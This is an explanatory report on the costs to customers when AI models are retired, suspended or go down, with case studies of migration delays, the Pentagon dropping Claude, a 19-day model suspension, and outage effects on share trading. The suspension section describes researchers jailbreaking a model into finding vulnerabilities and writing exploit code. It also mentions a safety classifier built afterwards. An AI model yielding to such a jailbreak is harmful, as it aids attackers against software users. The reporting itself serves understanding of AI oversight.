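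Notice periods matter more because the models don't last long. Anthropic tells users that it has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. Verint, which has over a dozen products that use language models, reports having to migrate each one roughly every 12 months.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to migrate and deprives researchers of models they need for comparisons. It keeps the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again one day. It also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts. Anthropic reports that in a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. The company then published a guide to changing models.

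Preserving the weights would let Anthropic bring a model back if investigators cleared it after a grounding, but it doesn't help a customer whose software has stopped working in the meantime. OpenAI has a more practical option, as it may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. A company that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would presumably not make that offer.

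### Do customers use the notice they get?

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 3,933 connected to models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of the matches by hand, and Kim used their judgements to correct for false matches. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown.

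The coders classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to live software that had broken, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and most of the rest as tidying up lists of models. If 82% of migrations were late, then about a third of all migrations were such repairs. The true share could be higher, because developers do not always mention a failure when they describe a change. Kim also could not count projects that never migrated.

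Popular open-source projects were just as late as obscure ones, which suggests that the delays aren't only due to hobby projects, whose owners may not care if a feature fails for a month. Experience didn't seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although fixes came sooner in later retirements.

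Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, about 13% of migrations were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models. Kim's regression implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by at least 60%.

The evidence that longer notice reduces late migration is weaker than it looks, because it relies heavily on the Assistants API. Leaving that service would have required developers to rewrite parts of their software, which may have made them plan ahead. Without it, the average share of late migrations falls only from 89% for retirements with 60 to 114 days' notice to 77% for those with about six to eight months. These figures do not include Kim's correction for false matches. Anthropic ran all the short-notice retirements in this comparison and OpenAI ran all the longer-notice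 ones, so differences between their customers could explain part of the gap.

Developers may also pay more attention to a firm date. After Anthropic shut down three of its models on about 60 days' notice, the number of fixes in the following week was 25 times the earlier weekly average. When Google postponed the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown, migrations instead continued at a fairly steady rate for months. Kim cannot tell whether this was because Google shut the model down gradually or because fewer projects depended on it.

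### When a customer loses its supplier

When a provider retires a model, it usually offers a successor. Customers who lose access to a whole provider need another company's model, and two cases from 2026 show how much the difficulty of switching can vary.

Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. On August 28, 2026, after SpaceX had acquired Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end the tool's access to its models and proposed a shutoff date of November 12. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for.

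Losing OpenAI's models looks manageable for most Cursor users. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI served 5% of the tool's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, and Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The chief executive had an interest in playing down the loss, but users could choose other models from the same menu. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, users can also connect their own OpenAI account, though not for features such as autocomplete and background agents.

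The US military had a harder time replacing Claude, which in early 2026 was the only AI model on its classified systems. After Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's technology. But the order gave the Defense Department and other agencies already using Claude six months to phase it out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Defense officials acknowledged that removing it would be complex.

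Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude after a six-month period. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports an official's account that staff were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, a task Claude had previously done. Maven, Palantir's intelligence analysis and targeting platform, contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Many of the people quoted were anonymous and liked Claude, so they may have exaggerated the difficulty.

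Some users also delayed because they expected the dispute to end, and the courts gave them some reason to. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on August 27 in its challenge to the wider federal restrictions. But an appeals court in Washington upheld the military ban on September 25, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the vote was two to one and that the California ruling remains in place.

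The Pentagon missed its six-month deadline, which fell in early September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that the department was still moving its classified work off Claude and was poised to finish by October. The department later told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, about eight months after the designation.

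### What a phase-out period reveals

When an organisation sets its own phase-out period, it estimates how long it needs to replace a tool. This can be more informative than a survey because the organisation bears the consequences if the estimate is wrong. The Pentagon's six-month period for phasing out Claude is especially useful evidence because the government wanted to stop using it at once and had strong reasons to make the change look easy.

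Other deadlines are less informative. Cursor's 76 days came from a contract, and Anthropic's 60 days are a general promise to customers with very different needs. Even the Pentagon's six months is only a rough guide. Officials may have picked it because it was a round number, and people who can still use a tool for that long may not hurry to replace it. In an emergency, the department might have switched faster by accepting less testing, or done some of the work without AI, as the staff using Excel did.

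The estimate can still help to price a sudden withdrawal. Suppose that replacing a model takes *T* days, the provider gives *N* days' notice, and the organisation loses *L* dollars for each day it has neither the old model nor a replacement. If it starts work as soon as it receives the notice, the total cost is roughly

$$C = S + L \times \max(0,\; T - N)$$

where *S* is again the switching cost. An insurer that needs 90 days to replace the model in its claims software, and loses $5,000 a day without one, pays only the switching cost if it has six months' notice. With 60 days' notice it loses another $150,000, and with none it loses $450,000. This probably understates the gap, because work done in a hurry tends to cost more.

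By this reasoning, if the Pentagon had lost Claude overnight in March, some of its classified systems could have gone without a language model for up to eight months. The phase-out provides little evidence of *L*, the daily loss, because the military kept using Claude for most of that time.

### Are planned migrations too cheap to tell us anything?

There is a good deal of evidence that routine migrations cost little. Most migrations in Kim's data changed only two files, and Verint ended up with a system that was cheaper, faster and at least as accurate. Tursio fixed every failed test by rewriting its prompts. If the product is simple and the replacement model is good, a forced change may take an engineer no more than an afternoon. But routine migrations may cost little because companies plan them, which would make them poor evidence about emergencies.

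But customers who get long notice may still fail to plan. Many of the projects in Kim's study had months of warning and still repaired their software only after it failed. Just 27% of late fixes arrived within a month of the shutdown. Some of these delays must have been harmless, since the owners of an important product would presumably have acted sooner. Even so, the delays suggest that a safety plan should not assume that customers have a replacement ready.

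Having a successor model probably does more than planning to keep routine migrations cheap. Between 68% and 74% of the migrations that named a new model stayed with the same provider, and only 8% switched to a different one. Grounding a model family could take the recommended successor out of service along with the suspect model. Most of these customers would then have to compare models from several companies, as Verint did. They would have to do so while their product was down, because the notice OpenAI promises does not apply when safety requires a faster withdrawal.

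## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days?

After a US government order, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all customers without notice on June 12, 2026, three days after its release. The model returned on July 1. Hua tracked programmers who had used Fable 5 and found that most of them switched to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model. They completed almost as large a share of the work they started as before. By that measure the loss was small, but they had had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5.

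### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that they wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which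 the official thought could happen within weeks.

The order was an export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. The restriction on foreign nationals inside the country follows from the "deemed exports" rule. The law firm Steptoe explains that under this rule, giving a foreign national access to a controlled product in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

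The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The same could happen if a government grounded a model family but exempted hospitals, for example. Unless the provider could identify hospitals on the day of the order, it might cut them off too.

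Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. In its June 12 statement, it objected that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour and left the other safeguards working. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

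If those tests are right, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models. Anthropic was testing its own product, although it says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. On June 12 officials also had to consider whether someone would soon find a broader jailbreak. Amazon, which had given the warning, has expertise in security, and Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, backed the administration. But a group of security leaders urged the government to lift the controls because the controls deprived defenders of the best models. Others had little sympathy for Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who pointed out that the company had itself advertised how dangerous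 its product was.

### What customers lost and what came back

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. The Estonian technology site am.ee, citing Anthropic's notice to developers, reported that new sessions in Anthropic's own products opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error. API requests to Fable 5 failed. People using the chat app could therefore carry on at once with another model, but companies whose software was set to use Fable 5 had to change it or rely on a fallback they had already built. Customers of cloud resellers lost the model too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS said it was revoking access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

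Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's own platforms. Cloud customers waited somewhat longer.

Fable 5 was also slightly less useful after its return. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic's software passed those requests to Opus 4.8. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about both changes and claims that the model now refused basic questions about biology.

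It took 19 days to settle a dispute about one narrow jailbreak, even though Anthropic understood the technique and could train a classifier to block it. An attempted takeover would be harder to investigate, because investigators might not know what had gone wrong or which other models had the same fault. Fable 5's suspension was probably closer to the shortest plausible length than to a typical one.

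### How Hua measured the loss

Hua's study, published in November 2026, uses pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, and merging it means accepting the change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it, so Hua could see from public records which model a developer was using.

The 297 affected developers each opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The 8,908 controls opened pull requests naming Opus 4.8 between May 26 and July 15 and none naming Fable 5. In the two weeks before the release, the affected developers and a sample of the controls looked similar. Developers in both groups typically opened about 35 pull requests, and the affected developers merged 92.7% of theirs within seven days, compared with 91.5% for the sampled controls.

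Hua divides the affected group's work into four phases. Hua excludes the weekend after the shutdown and the day the model returned, because pull requests from those days might contain code written in an earlier phase.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Labelled pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests merged within 7 days | Pull requests per developer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | May 26 to June 9 | None | 92.7% | 4.8 |
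| Fable 5 available | June 9 to 12 | 82.3% | 94.6% | About 10 |
| Suspension | June 15 to 30 | 0.9% | 91.8% | 5.0 |
| After the return | July 2 to 15 | 26.9% | 90.5% | 5.2 |

"Labelled" pull requests are those that credit Claude, while the last two columns cover all pull requests these developers opened. The figure of about ten a day is calculated from Hua's totals. During the suspension, 74.6% of the labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8, so most of the affected developers' visible work with Claude used the obvious substitute.

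The raw merge rates fell a little during the suspension, then fell further after Fable 5 came back, which suggests that something besides the model was changing. Hua uses a difference-in-differences regression to separate the model's effect from other changes. It compares each developer's seven-day merge rate with their own record and uses the control group to adjust for good and bad days. The main result is how much higher the affected group's merge rate was, on average, in the two phases with Fable 5 than during the suspension.

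### Losing the model barely changed the merge rate

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval: −1.4 to +4.3), which is not statistically significant. For a developer who opens 35 pull requests a week, a loss of 1.4 points would mean about one fewer merged on time every two weeks. A loss of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would mean about three fewer.

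These figures describe the effect of having access to Fable 5, but developers did not use it for everything. Scaled up to the pull requests that used the model, the estimate is 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. That interval includes an eight-point loss, which would be serious for a company that depended on the model for all its programming.

Hua's placebo test compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5's release and should have found a difference close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with zero but almost twice the size of the main result. The gap between the two groups may therefore change by a couple of points for reasons unrelated to Fable 5. Allowing for a steady weekly trend among the affected developers hardly changed the main estimate, which rose to 1.6 points.

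The timing is another reason to doubt that even the 1.4 points reflect the model. If Fable 5 caused the improvement, it should have been largest in the three days in June when developers used the model most. But Hua's figures imply a difference of roughly 0.7 points in June and 2.2 points in July, when Fable 5's share of labelled work was a third as large. Both estimates are very imprecise, so this may be chance.

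Hua repeated the analysis with different weightings, samples and definitions of success. Most of the estimates fell between −0.1 and +3.7 points, and only one was statistically significant. That version included all the developers' pull requests, labelled or not, and gave each developer equal weight. Its estimated benefit of access was 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). With about 18 versions, roughly one significant result would be expected by chance.

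That result is still worth considering because the main estimate gives each pull request equal weight and therefore mostly reflects the heaviest users. When Hua counted at most 20 pull requests per developer, the estimate was also 3.6 points, but it was not statistically significant. A typical developer's loss may have been larger than the main estimate.

The number of pull requests is harder to interpret. The affected developers opened slightly more per day during the suspension than before the release, so they don't appear to have slowed down. But they opened about twice as many per day in the three days when they had Fable 5, which, taken alone, looks like a large benefit followed by a large loss.

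Much of the spike probably comes from how Hua chose the group. Developers qualified by opening a pull request with Fable 5 in those three days, so the group favors people who were busy then. All three were also working days, whereas the other phases include weekends, and people may have set aside time to try a new model. Output reached only 5.2 a day after Fable 5 returned, which is further evidence against a doubling, though developers were then using it for much less of their work. Hua does not estimate the suspension's effect on output because the way the study sampled its control group makes that comparison unreliable.

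### Could the study have missed a larger loss?

A merge in these data means little more than that the author was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors themselves merged 95% of those that were merged, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median pull request took less than half an hour to merge. These developers were also already merging over 90% of their pull requests, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate.

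Hua looks for effects on outcomes that had more room to change. Only about three quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and access to Fable 5 made no detectable difference to that share, though the interval runs from −5.8 to +5.8 points. Developers later reversed only 0.3% of the affected group's merged changes, with no difference between the two models. Neither measure would capture extra time that programmers spent correcting Opus 4.8's mistakes before opening a pull request. In an experiment that Hua cites, Merali found that each year of progress in models cut the time people needed for set tasks by about 8%. A suspension could erase a saving like that without changing the merge rate.

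The data also cover a small part of these developers' work. About 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code name the model in their description. Of the 253 affected developers who were active during the suspension, 84 opened a pull request that credited Claude, and the main estimate for that phase uses about 7% of the group's work. Some of the rest may have been done with rival coding tools, which the data do not identify. When Hua used all the pull requests, weighted equally, the estimate was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). This estimate is less likely to miss work that moved to other tools, but it dilutes any effect because few of those pull requests are known to have used Fable 5.

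One developer accounts for more than a quarter of the labelled pull requests after the return, because their custom credit line mentions Claude without naming a model. The version that caps each developer at 20 pull requests limits that person's influence, which is another reason to take its higher estimate seriously.

Fable 5's return also coincided with other changes. Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on June 30, and the two weeks that followed included a US national holiday, the new classifier and the temporary limit on using Fable 5. Any of these could help explain why only 26.9% of labelled pull requests named Fable 5 again. Developers may also have stayed with other models out of habit, or because many had not found Fable 5 much better than Opus 4.8.

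Benchmarks suggest that Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in existing software projects, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua's main explanation for the small effect is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the weaker model can already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. If that is typical, developers would have kept the hardest problems on a benchmark for themselves.

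The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was also narrower in practice, because Opus 4.8 took over when Fable 5's safeguards led it to refuse a request. This happened in about one in five runs of Terminal-Bench, a different coding benchmark, where Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points.

The short period of access matters more than any of these statistical problems. Three days is not long enough for a team to rewrite its prompts around a model, let alone train staff on it or promise customers something that only it can do. Opus 4.8 had come out less than two weeks before Fable 5, so people going back to it still had prompts and habits that suited it, and switching probably took them almost no effort. Developers who try a new model within three days are also unusual, and may find it easier than most to change back. The same 19-day suspension could have been much more disruptive after a year of access.

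The comparison would also miss any slowdown that users moving from Fable 5 caused on Opus 4.8, because it would have affected the controls too. The extra load may have been modest, since only a small minority of users had built anything on Fable 5 by then. It could be much larger if a provider withdrew a model that most of its customers relied on.

### Do upgrades tell the same story?

In addition to the suspension, Hua studies Anthropic's releases in 2026. If a better model helps developers finish more work, their merge rate should rise when they upgrade to one. The main analysis covers 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests across five upgrades. It compares each developer's work with the old model in the week before a release with their work with the new model in the week after.

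The merge rate fell by 0.9 points on average (−1.9 to +0.2). It fell after all five upgrades, though none of the drops was significant alone. The new models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced. Hua left out three other upgrades, two because too few suitable developers had switched and one because an earlier exploratory analysis had already used its data. With those three included, the average change is −0.4 points (−1.4 to +0.6).

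The fall in merge rates probably doesn't mean the new models were worse, because rates also fell by 0.7 points among developers who didn't switch, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after one of the releases. The share of pull requests that failed an automated check barely changed (+0.3 points, −1.4 to +2.0), so there is little sign that the newer models wrote more reliable code either.

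For the number of pull requests merged each week, Hua could use developers who had not switched as a control group. Those who switched merged 2.4% more than the others, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Of the study's results, this one gives the least support to the conclusion that the best model is dispensable, because the upper end of the interval would be a large gain for a software company to lose.

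Developers chose when to upgrade, and those who switch early may be better at using new tools. That should make upgrades look more useful than they are, yet the merge rate did not improve. The upgrades also avoid the problem of short access, since most developers had probably used the old model for weeks or months. They support the view that one step between neighbouring models makes little difference to how much work programmers complete. They are much weaker evidence about a drop of several steps, which Fable 5's users would have faced if Opus 4.8 had been suspended too.

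### What is known about businesses

There is much less evidence about companies than about programmers. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* is a first-hand account by the software vendor Cosmic, which moved customers' automated workflows to Opus 4.8 during the suspension and offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again on July 1. The workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. Such defaults may partly explain Fable 5's slow recovery in Hua's data. Cosmic has an interest in showing that its product coped well, and it doesn't report whether the quality of customers' work changed.

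Anthropic bore some of the cost by offering partial refunds to customers who had upgraded their accounts after June 9 and cancelled before June 20, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*. Other subscribers had less to be refunded, because Fable 5 was due to be free for them only until June 22, as am.ee reported. Many of them would have had to pay extra to use it during the last nine days of the suspension anyway.

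The organisations that lost Mythos 5 may have suffered more. They used it to find weaknesses in important software before attackers did, and Anthropic claimed that no other model was as good at this. Even those that regained access on June 26 had gone two weeks without it. The security leaders argued in their open letter that the order had harmed defenders, but nobody has published a count of the vulnerabilities that went unfixed, and a study of programmers' merge rates cannot measure that harm.

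Much of the other writing about the suspension offers predictions or sensible advice, but not evidence that firms lost money. Gartner, a research firm, told technology executives to choose a fallback based on each task's risk instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic switch, and to pause any work that couldn't tolerate changes in quality or safety behaviour. Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Kahn suggested that the order might put investors off Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

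A fallback model from the same provider can also fail along with the provider's other services. On June 23, while Fable 5 was still suspended, errors affected several Claude models across the chat app, the API and Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Some customers who had switched to another Claude model may therefore have been unable to use that one either.

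## How much activity stops during an outage?

The main AI services fail often, but usually for no more than a few hours. The clearest evidence of what stops during an outage comes from the stock market, where trading volume was about 6% below average during major ChatGPT outages in 2023. It is harder to tell how many of the missing trades investors made later, or what would happen if an outage lasted for weeks.

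### How often the services fail

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collects the fault reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to August 2024. The median ChatGPT incident took 79 minutes to resolve, and the median Claude incident took 56 minutes. Each company resolved over 90% of its incidents within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted more than a day. Both chatbots typically had a new incident about every two days. Many incidents were too small to count as outages, and ChatGPT had no recorded outage on 89% of days.

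OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and the number peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Average availability therefore probably understates the time lost by people who use these services at work in the United States.

Providers also publish uptime, the percentage of the past 90 days that each service was available. The March figures below come from OpenAI's status page and the June figures from Anthropic's. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives the April figure, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the September figures.

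| About 90 days to | Service | Uptime | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.91% | 2 hours |
| March 2026 | OpenAI API | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| Late April 2026 | Claude API | 99.05% | 20 hours |
| June 10, 2026 | Claude app | 98.82% | 25 hours |
| June 10, 2026 | Claude API | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| September 4, 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.64% | 8 hours |
| September 4, 2026 | OpenAI API | 99.94% | 1 hour |
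| September 4, 2026 | Claude app | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| September 4, 2026 | Claude API | 99.5% | 11 hours |

A person with a 40-hour week would have been at work for about six of the Claude app's 25 hours of downtime if the downtime had been spread evenly over day and night. Most of it came in short periods. Anthropic's log for August 12 to 26 lists incidents on 10 of the 15 days, ranging from a six-minute login problem to errors that lasted just over four hours.

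Uptime can understate how long some users have trouble. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counts each minute of a partial outage, which affects a fairly small fraction of users, as 0.3 of a minute. Over 19 months, this weighting reduced ChatGPT's recorded outages from 5,185 minutes to 2,744. If OpenAI still uses this method, the eight hours in the September row could represent up to 26 hours in which some users couldn't use the service normally.

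The recorded length of an incident can overstate how long users were without the service. In ChatGPT incidents, about 68% of OpenAI's resolution time passed after engineers had put a fix in place, while they checked that it worked. Many users may already have had the service back during those checks.

Counts of incidents are even less useful. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), which collects the company's status reports, shows that at least one incident was open during 58% of the hours in July 2026. Yet ChatGPT's uptime was 99.64% over a 90-day period that included July. Many of the incidents concern billing, advertising or other side features. One incident in November, which stayed open for almost four days, involved declined payments on certain business credit cards.

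A fault outside the model can still stop someone's work. According to Anthropic, a failure at Microsoft in November 2026 caused errors for many customers for about a day when Claude tried to search or read their email and calendars. ChatGPT's connection to the same Microsoft service had problems at around the same time. Both chatbots could still answer questions, but that was little help to a person who needed them to find an email.

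### Why Downdetector counts don't measure harm

News reports about outages often quote Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. Its counts are useful for timing outages. In the ChatGPT outage of April 10, 2024, which Chu and colleagues reconstruct, reports began to climb at around 17:30, roughly half an hour before the official record begins. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, found the cause at 20:39 and applied a fix ten minutes later, after which reports dropped sharply.

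The number of outage reports is a poor guide to how much harm an outage does. When several services failed on September 3, 2026, US reports peaked at over 35,000 for ChatGPT and roughly 1,400 for Claude, according to Notebookcheck. But the longer of Claude's two incidents lasted almost three hours, while ChatGPT's lasted just under two. The 25-fold difference in reports probably reflects how many people use each service more than how much each person lost.

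Users filed around 500 reports about Gemini, Google's chatbot, that day, though Google announced no outage. Google may have failed to announce a real fault, or some people may have blamed the wrong service. News coverage can also prompt more users to file reports, which would raise the count even if no more people were affected.

Downdetector also counts a report from someone who wanted a recipe the same as one from someone about to miss a deadline. API failures may hardly appear in its data, because it relies on reports from people, and a shopper whose customer-service chatbot stops working will probably blame the shop. Automated monitoring avoids some of these problems. ThousandEyes, a company that continuously monitors internet services, dates the start of the June 23 Claude outage to about 14:20 UTC in its *Claude Outage Analysis* (2026). But automated monitoring can't show what users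 were trying to do either.

### Share trading falls by about 6%

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines how trading in US shares changed while ChatGPT was down. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin teach.

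The fall was larger for companies with fresh news, which makes sense if investors use ChatGPT to interpret earnings reports and other announcements. It was also larger for companies whose owners included many "transient" institutions, investment firms that buy and sell frequently, so the effect probably isn't confined to amateurs.

Cheng and colleagues also find that during outages each trade moved the price less, and returns varied less. A trade tends to move the price more when others in the market suspect that the trader knows something they don't. One plausible explanation is that some of the missing trades would have come from people who had used ChatGPT to understand the news.

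Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) cites industry figures showing that over 40% of retail investors (individuals trading with their own money) use generative AI for investment decisions. The figures don't measure how much of their trading depends on it.

Outages may also affect which shares people buy. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared investors' trades with AI sentiment, a measure of how favourably an AI system assesses a company. Retail trades began to follow AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the match weakened during outages. Total trading volume would not show this change if investors kept trading but chose different shares.

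A 6% fall in the whole market could hide a much larger change among the people who use ChatGPT to trade. If non-users carry on as usual, then

$$\text{fall in total volume} = \text{users' share of volume} \times \text{fall in users' trading}$$

If users normally account for 20% of trading, a 6% fall means they cut their own trading by 30%. If they account for 60%, they cut it by only 10%. It's impossible to tell which is the case from the volume figures alone.

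The result from Cheng and colleagues is also more than three years old, and the effect could be larger or smaller today. Investors can now switch to several good rival chatbots, which should make an outage at one provider less disruptive. But more investors may now rely on AI, and some may have handed over whole tasks they used to do themselves.

### Could something else explain the fall?

A ChatGPT outage can serve as a natural experiment because investors don't decide when it happens, and its cause usually has nothing to do with the stock market. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examines incidents at Microsoft, identifies infrastructure problems as the main cause of failures in language-model services.

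The timing of outages isn't random, however. The peak hours in Chu and colleagues' study overlap with most of the US trading day, and trading is normally heaviest just after the market opens and just before it closes. If researchers compared trading during a lunchtime outage with the average for the whole day, the outage would appear to reduce trading even if it had no effect. They need to compare it with trading at the same time on other days.

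A surge in demand for ChatGPT could also cause an outage. If that happened on days with a lot of financial news, outages would coincide with unusually heavy trading, and the true effect of losing ChatGPT would be larger than 6%. The estimate could instead be too high if a failure at a cloud company took down both ChatGPT and some brokers' apps, because trading would then fall even if no investor had ever used ChatGPT.

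Researchers can guard against such problems by using fixed effects, a statistical method that removes stable differences, such as some shares always trading more than others. They can also repeat the analysis with some observations left out, in case a few unusual ones produce the result. A third precaution is a placebo test, which Hua ran for Fable 5. If the same method found a 6% fall at times when ChatGPT was working, the outages would not be a good explanation.

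The larger fall in trading for companies with news helps check Cheng and colleagues' result, because a generally quiet afternoon should affect companies with and without news about equally. But interest in an announcement often fades within hours, so trading in a company with morning news might fall by the afternoon anyway. The fairest comparison would be with companies that had similar news on days without an outage.

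WashU Olin's account gives another reason to think that ChatGPT changed how people trade. Other things that changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 might also have affected trading, but it is hard to think of one that would stop during ChatGPT's outages and resume afterward.

The main remaining weakness is that the data cover only eight outages. They affect thousands of shares, but all the shares in one outage experience the same market conditions, so a few unusually quiet days could have a large influence on the result. It seems likely that losing ChatGPT reduced trading, but the exact figure of 6% deserves less confidence.

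### Is less trading a loss?

A fall in trading shows that people were using ChatGPT, but not that they were worse off without it. Some investors will have missed a good trade and others will have avoided a bad one. One investor's profit can also come at another's expense. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that hedge funds that relied on AI earned higher returns, and uses ChatGPT outages to test whether AI was the cause. If an outage costs such a fund money, some of that money may stay with the investors the fund would have traded against.

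The effect of an outage on other investors seems to depend on who stops trading. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022) studied outages at stockbrokers, which prevent customers from trading at all. During outages at Robinhood, an app popular with inexperienced investors, the shares that retail investors favoured became easier to trade and their prices less volatile. Outages at traditional brokers had the opposite effect. Eaton and colleagues suggest that inexperienced investors tend to buy and sell the same shares at the same time, which makes it harder for the market to absorb their trades.

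A ChatGPT outage could make the stock market work better or worse. Xiaoxue He is concerned that AI leads retail investors to trade in the same direction, which adds to risk across the market. If so, an outage might briefly make the market safer. Cheng and colleagues find that AI-assisted trading makes share prices reflect more information about companies in the long run. A few hours without ChatGPT would remove very little of that benefit, but a withdrawal lasting months might remove much more.

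The trading studies are therefore better evidence of how many people depend on AI than of how much they lose without it. A change in the number of shares traded doesn't measure the daily loss in the cost formula at the start of the report.

### Some work is late and some never happens

The cost of an outage also depends on how much of the missing work people do later. If an outage stops work worth *W*, and people later complete a fraction *r* of it, the cost is

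$$\text{cost} = (1-r)\,W + \text{cost of the delay}$$

Suppose investors normally trade 1 million shares of a company per hour, and a two-hour ChatGPT outage reduces trading by 6%, or 120,000 shares. If they trade 90,000 more shares than usual once ChatGPT is back, they have postponed three quarters of the missing trades and cancelled only 30,000 shares' worth. The 6% figure from 2023 measures trading during outages, so by itself it doesn't show how much trading was postponed and how much was cancelled. A researcher would have to look for unusually heavy trading in the following hours or days.

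Because of Anthropic's outage on November 13, 2026, some tasks that customers had scheduled for Claude ran more than two hours late, and Anthropic reported that others had not run at all. It also warned that security scans were behind schedule. A report that arrives two hours late may do no harm if nobody planned to read it until the afternoon. A skipped task can do more harm, especially if its owner doesn't notice.

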